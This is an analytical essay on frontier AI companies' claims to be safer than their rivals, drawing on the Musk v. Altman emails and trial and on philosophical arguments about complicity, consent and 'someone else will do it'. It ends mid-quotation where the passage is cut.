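# When every frontier AI developer claims to be the safer alternative to its rivals

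## How AI companies have cast their rivals as the danger

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems were founded by people who believed that very powerful AI was coming whatever they did, that the people closest to building it were the wrong people, and that the world would be safer with someone else in front. Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, made this argument to Elon Musk in an email on 25 May 2015. He wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the researchers would earn start-up-like pay if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a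 conversation. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many such emails, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and two OpenAI blog posts of 2024.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached at the time. In 2015 the obvious example was Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind the year before. Altman and Musk worried about catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm so large or so lasting that humanity might not recover, such as mass death, extinction, or one person or firm using AI to gain permanent control of everyone else. Altman's reasoning also needs a baseline, meaning what would happen if the developer did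 not take part. A new laboratory adds danger compared with a world where nobody builds AGI, but a more careful one might reduce it compared with a world where Google builds AGI first. The competitor-baseline argument justifies a dangerous project by what a less safe rival would otherwise build.

### DeepMind, OpenAI and the fear of one winner

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with the slogan of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg ranked AI as his number one existential risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. But in 2010 there was no dominant AGI company for DeepMind to accuse, and its founders did not present it as protection from one. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* describes Hassabis as more interested in curing diseases and in scientific discovery. When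 Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the press reported that the founders had asked for an ethics board as part of the deal, a precaution about their new owner.

The people who started OpenAI made two versions of the accusation. Musk's version, which he gave in court in 2026, concerns carelessness. He testified that he had once asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page answered that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Reuters' *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026) reports that Musk named that insult as the reason OpenAI exists and described an open-source nonprofit as the opposite of Google. This is one litigant's memory of a private conversation, and none of the 2015 and 2016 emails in the archive mentions it.

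Those emails do contain a charge of concentrating power. In June 2015 Altman proposed that the new laboratory create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future "that seems the safest". He added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Musk agreed to all of it. In December Altman's draft of the public announcement said that AI should not "be concentrated in the hands of the few", and that OpenAI, as a nonprofit, would have no duty to generate financial returns. By February 2016 Musk was telling Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of "their one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he gave his aide Sam Teller a statement for a *New York Times* columnist, which said that no one company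 or person should control AI's power and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

Altman's proposed remedy still left control with a few people. In the same June email, he suggested that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was not obvious how to do that, he, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide. The plan for openness also had limits. In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the archive warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, largely agreed. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He said OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that the "open" meant everyone should share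 the benefits. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

Seeing DeepMind as the danger also pushed OpenAI's founders to move quickly. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless beside Google or Facebook. He pressed for a significant result within six to nine months and for paying whatever it took to hire the best people, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". The moral claim helped with hiring. On launch day, as DeepMind prepared large counteroffers, Altman relayed a staff joke that DeepMind's offers did not have "do the right thing" on their side. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that keeping it meant putting more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noted at other institutions. None of this makes the founders insincere. Brockman's email also argued that it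 does not matter who wins if everyone dies, and that OpenAI should not destroy the world in a race to the finish. Still, a reputation for being the safer laboratory helped OpenAI attract money and talent from its first day, so the founders had reasons to claim it whether or not it was true.

Within two years OpenAI's founders were making the same charge against each other. In the summer of 2017 they agreed that OpenAI needed far more money than donations would bring, and began to negotiate a for-profit structure. On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He noted Musk's fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship" and said that he and Brockman shared it. He argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to". He also told Altman that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive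 kept changing, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk had already addressed the concern about his control a week earlier, when he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, and that he expected to end with about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. He did not repeat that argument. Nine minutes after Sutskever's email he broke off the talks and told the others to do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit.

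### The companies that came out of OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI in February 2018. Josh Achiam, now the company's chief futurist, testified in 2026 that Musk had told an all-staff meeting he would pursue AGI elsewhere, and fast, because he feared what somebody else would do with it. Achiam said he told Musk this sounded reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Dario Amodei, then a colleague at OpenAI, later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety", according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom. Brockman told the jury that Musk had announced he would not work on safety because catching up mattered most, and recalled him saying, "If the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not, there's no purpose." Neither man is a neutral witness, since Brockman is a defendant and Achiam holds a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million. But the reasoning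 they attribute to Musk is coherent, because cautious developers can't protect anyone if a careless one reaches AGI first.

Amodei left too, and in 2021 he and six other former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic. *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company's March 2023 statement of its position, accused no competitor by name. It argued that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless, and that fast progress could set off races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. It attributed the danger to commercial and national competition, which affects Anthropic as much as anyone. The essay justified Anthropic's participation on scientific grounds, arguing that some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study them.

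Anthropic later made the competitor-baseline argument explicitly in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. The company called its position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. It also hopes to raise its rivals' standards by example, which it calls a race to the top. Amodei has been more personal in interviews. When he explained to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 why he had left OpenAI, he said that the leaders of such a company must be honest people with sincere motives, and that anyone who works for leaders without these qualities is contributing to something bad. *Core Views* contains no such accusation about character.

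xAI had a different complaint. Musk registered the company in March 2023, the month in which he also signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for six months. In April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its AI to lie, by which he meant political correctness, and that he would build a "TruthGPT" instead. When he presented xAI in July he offered a theory of safety to go with this. An AI that wanted above all to understand the universe would find humanity an interesting part of it and would have a reason to keep people around. The fault he saw in his rivals was dishonesty and political bias, and his remedy was a better goal for the machine. He said much less about how xAI would test whether a model had in fact acquired that goal.

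Sutskever took part in the OpenAI board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer put it to Altman that Sutskever had told the board of a consistent pattern of lying, and Altman disputed the lawyer's account of the testimony. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, and its launch statement did not mention Altman's removal. The company promised to pursue one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, without the distraction of product cycles and with a business model that would insulate safety from short-term commercial pressure. It also promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible, provided that safety stayed ahead. It named no rival, but the product cycles and commercial pressure it described fit any laboratory that sells a chatbot.

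"Safer" has therefore meant several different things. If a developer publishes the weights of a powerful model, the learned numbers needed to run it, this spreads power and counts in the developer's favour by the standard of Altman's June 2015 email, but Musk's unnamed correspondent would object that it arms the unscrupulous. Safe Superintelligence would ask why the developer was releasing a product at all, and Musk in 2023 would have asked whether the model spoke candidly about politics. Refusing certain customers can also count as safety. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic because the company wanted to restrict uses such as mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and rivals then accepted the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic had rejected, as Axios reported. A company may be safer than a rival by its own standard and less safe by the rival's, which is one reason so many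 of them can claim to be the safer one without lying.

### Developers that argue on other grounds

Not every frontier developer claims to be the safer alternative to its rivals. DeepMind did not do so at its founding, and some of its competitors have never made safety their main selling point.

Mistral and DeepSeek are the clearest exceptions. Three French researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 and presented it as an open, European alternative to an emerging oligopoly. Their complaint about concentrated power concerned markets, censorship and dependence on American suppliers, and said little about catastrophe. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI and compared talk of it to talk of creating God. The argument that the right people must build AGI first assumes that AGI is coming, which he rejects.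 DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, also in 2023. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said in interviews that he is motivated by curiosity about general intelligence and a wish to see China originate technology instead of following. He treats OpenAI as a company to catch up with, and its closed models as a temporary advantage.

Meta is a mixed case. The *OpenAI Email Archives* show that Musk's statement of April 2016 answered a press inquiry, which reported that Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had called Musk's fears "hysterical" and had said that AI catastrophe seemed much less likely than widespread disease or violence. By July 2024 Zuckerberg was arguing in an open letter that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives, partly because it would keep power out of the hands of a few companies. This was close to OpenAI's original position, but he was now using it against closed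 developers such as OpenAI. In another letter a year later, he contrasted Meta's plan for "personal superintelligence" with rivals who, he wrote, wanted to direct the technology centrally and automate all valuable work. He also warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Safety appears in both letters, alongside a commercial case for open models and an appeal to individual freedom, but Meta's reason for building AI does not depend on it.

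Microsoft had an ordinary business reason for looking at OpenAI. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, testified at the Musk trial that Google's new chips and technical advances had seemed to be leaving Microsoft and others behind, according to KTVU. Microsoft began to describe its own approach as the safer one only in November 2025, when Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who by then headed Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build what he called humanist superintelligence. He said it would stay under human control and serve practical ends, and he contrasted it with a race to AGI.

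### Musk v. Altman

The founders' accusations against one another reached a federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had obtained $38 million in donations from him by promising a nonprofit that would put safe development first, and had then turned it into a business to enrich themselves. He sought $150 billion in damages and the removal of both men. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit, that it had needed private investment to pay for computing power and scientists, and that Musk wanted to help his own AI company (Reuters, *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'*, 2026).

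Musk and Altman each said they had wanted to keep AGI out of any single person's control, and ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) notes that each camp accused the other man of seeking such control. Before the trial, OpenAI (2024) published emails and messages in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* to show that Musk had demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive in 2017, and that OpenAI had refused because this would go against its mission. Altman told the jury that Musk had at first wanted 90 per cent of the equity. He said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk replied that perhaps it should pass to his children. Musk had described his control as temporary but would not commit to that in a contract, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI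 Chat With Musk*.

In reply, Musk's lawyers questioned the financial motives and honesty of OpenAI's leaders. They read out Brockman's private journal for 2017, in which he described a chance "to get out from Elon" and worked out that it might bring him a billion dollars. His stake in OpenAI is now worth close to $30 billion. The lawyers also questioned Altman at length about former colleagues and board members who had called him dishonest. Altman answered that he believed he was trustworthy and that he had not tried to deceive the board. Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who has sat on OpenAI's board since 2024, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety.

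Musk's own company was the weak point in his case. He testified that the people who build AGI should be free of the need to create financial returns, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead counsel, asked whether running an AI company for profit creates a safety risk, and Musk said it creates some. When Savitt asked whether xAI suffers from that risk, Musk said yes, in an exchange that Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* also records. His best answer was that for-profit companies can do good and that he objected only to converting a charity into a business. This legal position is consistent, but it does not explain why AGI would be safer with xAI than with OpenAI, since by his own testimony both carry the risk of operating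 for profit.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers raised the same difficulty on 30 April, before the jury came in. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo wanted an expert witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, to be free to discuss human extinction. "We all could die," Molo said. According to Reuters, the judge answered that it was "ironic that your client, despite these risks, is creating a company" in "the exact same space". *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, has nearly the same sentence without the word "ironic". The Mendocino Voice has the judge saying that it was "also ironic" that Musk was developing the same technology. In that account, Molo had just called it ironic that OpenAI professed to care about AI safety yet wanted to keep the jury from hearing about extinction. The reports agree on the substance of her remark, and that she then closed the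 subject by saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

The jury did not settle who had sought control either. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, its nine members found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed his claims. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches a course on AI in litigation, said in Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* that the case had "ended on a calendar", with no answer on whether OpenAI had breached its mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal.

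## The argument from a worse competitor, premise by premise

Altman left most of his reasoning unstated in his 2015 email to Musk. A developer that spelled out the competitor-baseline argument in full would need six premises:

1. Someone will build the technology whether or not we do.
2. We would build it more safely than they would.
3. Our taking part changes who builds it or how.
4. That gain outweighs the speed and competition we add.
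5. No other course open to us does better.
6. If all this holds, building is permissible.

Premises 1 to 4 compare the world with the developer to the world without it. Premise 5 concerns what else the developer could do with its money and staff. Premise 6 is the only moral premise, and a person can accept all the others and still reject it. We need evidence about particular companies and how their rivals react to judge whether a developer is safer and whether its presence makes up for the competition it adds. The claims about inevitability, alternatives and permissibility are much the same for every developer that uses the argument.

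A company can use the argument to justify entering the field, as OpenAI's founders did, or to justify staying once it is at the frontier. Entering is compared with the existing field without the newcomer, while staying is compared with a field that a large developer has just left. The departing company's published methods would remain, many of its researchers would go to work for rivals, and competitors that had sped up in response to it might not slow down again. A company that was wrong to enter could therefore still be right to stay.

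The reverse can happen too, when the feared rival drops out. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had abandoned their attempt. In a 1985 memoir he recalled that his colleagues stayed, most of them for other reasons. Some were curious about the science, and others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan.

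Developers can also use the argument to justify relaxing a safeguard to keep up with a rival. Musk reasoned this way in his remark about sheep and wolves, if Brockman recalled it correctly. Using the argument this way weakens it, because premise 2 depends on a gap between the developer's conduct and its rival's, and every safeguard the developer drops narrows that gap.

### Whether someone else would build it as soon

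Premise 1 can mean that someone will build the technology eventually, or that someone will build it about as soon as the developer would. The first claim is easy to believe, because researchers have published many of the methods and several companies and governments want the result. But it gives the developer little reason to hurry. If a dangerous system would arrive five years later without the developer, the developer's participation takes away five years in which people could have worked on making such systems safe.

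Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts a high value on much shorter delays. In September 2026 he wrote that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the passage. If he is right, no developer can treat a year's acceleration as negligible, and premise 1 has to mean "as soon".

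It is hard to say how soon a replacement would come. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. Other laboratories had been experimenting with similar ideas, but critics of the industry argue that they invested heavily only after OpenAI's demonstration. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months after o1. A competitor can evidently follow a leader within months, which supports premise 1, but nobody knows how long DeepSeek would have taken without one.

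The answer also depends on how many companies stop. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate progress at the frontier and others will struggle to catch up. If so, premise 1 is roughly true when only one of them stops, because the other would carry on, but false if both stop. One critic has guessed that the world would gain five to ten years if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped. No model supports that guess, but even half that time would exceed the year or two that Amodei wants.

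A developer should also specify who "someone" is. For Altman, it was Google. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". These are different baselines with different delays, since the next American company may be months behind and a Chinese one further back. Alberto thinks China is far enough behind for the American companies to slow down without losing their lead. Amodei is less confident and wants tighter controls on chips and on the copying of models so that China can't overtake during a slowdown. A developer may reasonably worry about both kinds of rival, but if it cites a careless domestic competitor to justify entering the field and a foreign government to justify its speed, it should check the premises separately for each.

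Believing that dangerous AI is inevitable can also help make it so. Suppose that two companies would both prefer that nobody build a dangerous system, but each expects the other to do it. Each starts building so that the other won't be the only one, then takes the other's work as proof that it was right. Investors see two serious projects and fund a third. Legislators hear from the people who know most about the technology that nothing can stop it, and turn to problems they think they can solve. The founding of DeepMind, then OpenAI, then xAI partly fits this pattern. Some of these companies would have entered the field for the money anyway, so the belief explains only some of the growth.

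A single company may be right that it cannot stop AI development alone. If its rivals are already convinced that the technology is inevitable, they will build it regardless of what the company does. But it doesn't follow that nobody can stop it, because a government or a group of companies has options that one company lacks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He argues that technologies develop in the direction of money and that regulation changes where the money is.

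There are precedents for restraint, though none closely resembles AI. President Nixon renounced the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it, and the convention that banned such weapons came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran a huge programme. Most countries have also kept away from human reproductive cloning. Neither technology promised anything like the profits of AI, and biological weapons are much less useful to a military than a machine that can do most intellectual work. So these cases refute the claim that people never forgo a technology they could build, but they are weak evidence of how likely restraint is with AI.

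Amodei no longer treats the course of AI as fixed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risks depend on choices by the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, not on set odds. He writes that in a world with many able builders, how to build matters enormously, alongside whether to build. If those choices can change the size of the risk, they can presumably change the timing too, and his September essay asked the whole industry to slow down. That leaves a narrower version of premise 1, in which one company's abstention would not prevent the technology but joint action could delay it.

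### What else a worried developer could do

A company with billions of dollars and some of the world's best researchers has options besides building frontier models or doing nothing. It could abstain and say why, study safety without training frontier models, or campaign for rules that bind everyone. Premise 5 is easy to skip because the argument can feel complete once building looks better than doing nothing.

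The effect of abstaining depends largely on who abstains. A researcher who gives up work on AI capabilities may never find out whether it mattered, since someone else might have had the same ideas a month later. But refusing publicly can have more effect than withholding the work itself. Alberto says safety concerns entered the mainstream with a post by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. If one resignation can have that effect, a company that closed a business worth billions because its product might kill everyone would presumably have a much larger one. Defenders of Anthropic reply that its rivals would take on its customers and many of its staff and continue. Both sides are guessing, because no frontier developer has ever closed for this reason.

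Amodei also counts the loss of AI's benefits, such as cures for major diseases, as a reason to build. This is hard to reconcile with premise 1. Humanity would lose the cures if nobody built the technology, but if someone else builds it regardless, most of them will still arrive, perhaps later or from a worse developer. A developer that relies on premise 1 can count the delay or the danger of the rival's version as a reason to build, but not the loss of all the benefits.

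Another option is to do safety research without building frontier models. Anthropic objects in *Core Views on AI Safety* that some problems may appear only in the most capable systems. But premise 1 makes this option more attractive, because if others are going to build such systems, researchers can study those. Outside researchers would need access to them. Developers that publish their weights already give some access, though their models may trail the best closed ones. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give permanent, employee-like access to a team of outside evaluators, who would check its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. If such access becomes normal, fewer people will need to build frontier models to study them. But outside evaluators still can't decide what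 a company trains next.

The case for campaigning is that only binding rules apply to every competitor. Amodei agrees that laws are needed but thinks they take too long. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei therefore wants companies to set voluntary standards while legislation proceeds. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that the company proposing this is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

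Anthropic combines building with campaigning, so premise 5 requires comparing campaigning from the frontier with campaigning from outside it. A place at the frontier clearly gets the attention of rivals. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support soon after Amodei's September essay. Campaigning from the frontier has had less effect on governments. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. But outsiders have not persuaded either government to slow AI down, so this failure is not evidence that campaigning from outside works better.

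A company at the frontier also has an interest in the details of the laws it campaigns on. In 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, criticised New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of frontier models. He warned that it might endanger smaller companies by imposing multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, answered that it covered only companies spending over $100 million on computing power for their final training runs, and that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations. Clark had described his remarks as the kind of feedback Anthropic gives on many bills, and said the company wanted narrow transparency rules and ideally a single national standard. Later that year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a Californian transparency law. It has been more willing to accept regulation than some of its competitors, but it still had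 a commercial interest in these laws that a campaigner with nothing to sell would not have had.

So premise 5 is uncertain at best. It is most plausible for a developer whose rivals copy its safeguards and whose research needs models that outsiders can't get. It is least plausible for one that does little safety research and campaigns against regulation, because it gives up the main benefits that building frontier models was supposed to make possible.

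### George the chemist and the job someone else will take

Philosophers were debating "if I don't, someone else will" long before these companies existed. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in 1973, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older colleague offers him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George objects to such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will push the research more zealously.

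A utilitarian, who judges acts only by how much good or harm results, will tell George to take the job because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams doubted that this was right, and objected above all to the idea that it was obviously right. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains that he rejected the doctrine of negative responsibility, under which people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent others from doing as for what they do themselves. For Williams, each person has a special responsibility for their own actions. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, and he can't treat it as just another factor in a calculation shaped by other people's choices.

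George's position is very close to premises 1 and 2, except that he improves on the other candidate by being less zealous. He could work slowly, leaving the laboratory with a less effective weapons chemist. A frontier developer can't help in this way, because a company that works slowly falls behind the frontier and loses whatever influence it had there. It has to pursue capabilities as zealously as its rivals while being more careful about everything else.

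Jonathan Glover answered Williams from the consequentialist side in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, translated into Polish, with authorisation, as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*. Like Williams, he begins with a scientist who works on chemical weapons but wishes his country didn't. Glover notes that the scientist's excuse, that someone else would do the job if he didn't, would also cover a hired killer or the chief torturer in the South African police, since someone is always willing to take those jobs. Most people won't accept the excuse in those cases, but Glover thinks it is hard for consequentialists to refute.

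Glover therefore looks for consequences that the scientist has left out. The scientist could be doing useful research that the other candidates might never have chosen. Taking the job makes weapons research more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, whereas refusing on principle would discredit it a little. He also can't campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job meaning to do it badly, he must deceive his employers every day, and that habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough to justify refusing, and that a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept.

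A frontier developer has far more influence than that scientist. Glover says that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, and a leading AI company is closer in influence to Russell than to an unknown chemist. Investors see its decision to build as a sign that the field is worth entering, and young researchers see it as a sign that thoughtful people work there. Glover calls such effects spirals when they feed on themselves, as when people sell a falling currency because others are selling. A developer that ignores these effects has not yet worked out what its participation does.

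A developer also can't dismiss its contribution to speeding up AI development as too small to count. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's bowl of beans. Feeling guilty, on their next raid they each take a single bean from each of a hundred bowls. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, yet the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, causing a hundredth of it counts as a hundredth, not zero. The pace of AI development is a matter of degree, but being the first to build AGI is more like winning an election, where Glover agrees that a vote may make no difference if it doesn't change the winner.

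Glover has little sympathy for people who refuse only to keep their own hands clean. His example of this attitude is a line in Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that lies may come to rule the world, but not through the speaker. Glover admires people who live like this, but warns against confusing admiration for a person with agreement about what to do, because others may suffer the consequences of that person's refusal. Likewise, a researcher's resignation from a laboratory can be brave and still leave the world no safer, or even a little less safe.

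Both philosophers discuss how an example affects other people. Williams doubted that it mattered for George, whose decision was too private to influence anyone. The University of Notre Dame's abridged text, *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, also gives his view that an act sets a bad precedent only when people confusedly copy it in relevantly different circumstances, though the resulting harm is real. Glover accepted that his own approach could end badly if many people adopted it carelessly, and that a person might have to act on it in secret. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) describes the danger that people would excuse terrible behaviour with bad arguments that it made no difference. Frontier developers, by contrast, publish their reasons for building, and anyone who wants to start another laboratory can read them.

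### A 15 per cent risk in place of a 30 per cent one

An online debate about Anthropic put numbers on the argument. Suppose someone at the company puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if another company does. These figures are hypothetical but not extreme by industry standards. Amodei said in October 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. If the catastrophe killed all of the world's roughly eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 2.4 billion if the rival built AGI and 1.2 billion if Anthropic did.

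Subtracting one figure from the other gives the benefit of building only if Anthropic is sure to replace the rival. The person who offered the example accepted this and said that the figures were about which company builds AGI first. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of being first, the overall risk is a third of 15% plus two thirds of 30%, which is 25%. Taking part then reduces the risk by 5 percentage points instead of 15. If both companies build AGI whoever is first, and each system is an independent danger, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 40%, which is higher than the 30% risk from the rival alone. Anthropic's abstention might also delay the rival. If the delay were three years and each year of safety research reduced the risk by 5 points, the rival's system would carry a 15% risk, the same as Anthropic's.

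The comparison also sets a low bar for conduct. A developer that starts at 15% could drop safeguards until it reached 29%, and by this test it would still be right to build.

Suppose all the developer's factual premises are true. The figures already include every effect on speed and competition, the total risk is 15% if the company builds AGI and 30% if it doesn't, and no other course gets the risk below 15%. A consequentialist then concludes that the company may build it, and usually that it must, since refusing would double the chance of disaster. This conclusion depends on how high the risk would be if the company refused. If no one else could build AGI, refusing would bring the risk to zero, and the same consequentialist would call it monstrous to build AGI at a 15% risk.

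A defender of moral constraints believes some acts are wrong even if they lead to a better outcome. If several people plan to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself just because your attempt is less likely to succeed. Critics of Anthropic argue that building a machine with a substantial chance of killing everyone is plainly an act of this kind, and that other people's willingness to do it changes nothing. They add that rules against terrible acts exist for moments when the stakes are high and people have clever reasons to break them.

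The best reply is that the potential victims are still in danger if the company refrains, whereas an ordinary murder victim lives if the murderer holds back. The same eight billion people face a 30% risk if the company doesn't build, and each of them is more likely to survive if it does, so nobody is sacrificed for anyone else. The company's defenders compare it to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would probably die without it.

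But a surgeon who operated on a conscious adult without consent would wrong the patient even if the operation improved the odds, and nobody has agreed to the 15%. Doctors may presume the consent of an unconscious patient in an emergency, but the public can be asked. Even Williams's other famous example involves something close to consent. Jim, a visitor to a South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. The captives and the other villagers understand the offer and beg him to accept. AI companies have received no comparable request.

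The company can say that it could never get the consent of eight billion people, and that governments often expose their populations to risks without asking each citizen, as with vaccination programmes and nuclear deterrence. But governments have some public authority, and voters can remove them. The company can also say that any sensible person would choose a 15% risk over a 30% one. This is probably true if those are the only choices, but people who had a say might reject both and demand that their governments stop both companies. The need for consent therefore doesn't rule out building in every case, but it does oblige a developer that believes these numbers to state them plainly and to support the public's power to refuse, including the power to stop that developer.

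Many philosophers who accept moral constraints also believe that a person may sometimes break one to prevent a much greater harm. This is called a lesser-evil justification. In the standard case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Helen Frowe argued in 2018 that a bystander with such a justification is usually required to turn the trolley, unless that would require too great a sacrifice from her. The justification applies only if the harm prevented is substantially greater than the harm done and there is no less harmful way to prevent it, which is premise 5. Defenders of constraints could reasonably disagree about whether halving the risk is enough. They may also object that a rival company, unlike a trolley, can choose to stop. Many people who would turn the trolley would refuse to kill one hostage even if a kidnapper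 threatened to kill two otherwise.

Theorists of complicity consider what a person takes part in, as well as what difference he makes. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that each airman in the Allied bombing of Dresden was accountable for the destruction, even though so many aircraft took part that almost no single crew made a difference to it. His reason is that each airman intentionally did his part in a joint act. An AI company that calls the race dangerous and joins it anyway is in a similar position, though it is also trying to change the race. On this view, the company shares responsibility for the result even if someone else would have done the same thing in its place.

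It may still be right to take part. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), argue that complicity in wrongdoing always counts against an act but can be outweighed. One of their cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, where the killers controlled the camps and diverted aid to rebuild their forces. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew that winter to avoid helping the killers. Other sections stayed into 1995 because the refugees still needed doctors. A frontier developer that accepts all six premises can at most claim to be like the doctors who stayed, but those doctors had not helped create the emergency or hoped to make money from it.

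## Whether the argument licenses every developer that accepts it

None of the six premises refers to a particular company. If they justify Anthropic in building dangerous AI, they also justify any other developer for which they are true, and perhaps any developer that merely believes them. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, made this complaint in a video debate in 2025. He accepted that Anthropic's employees sincerely worry about controlling AI, but said that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) also reports the answer of his opponent, the YouTuber Rob Miles, who thought that Anthropic should change its approach to government. Miles said that the company was well placed to handle the safety problem, but that "it would be better if none of us ..." superintelligence.

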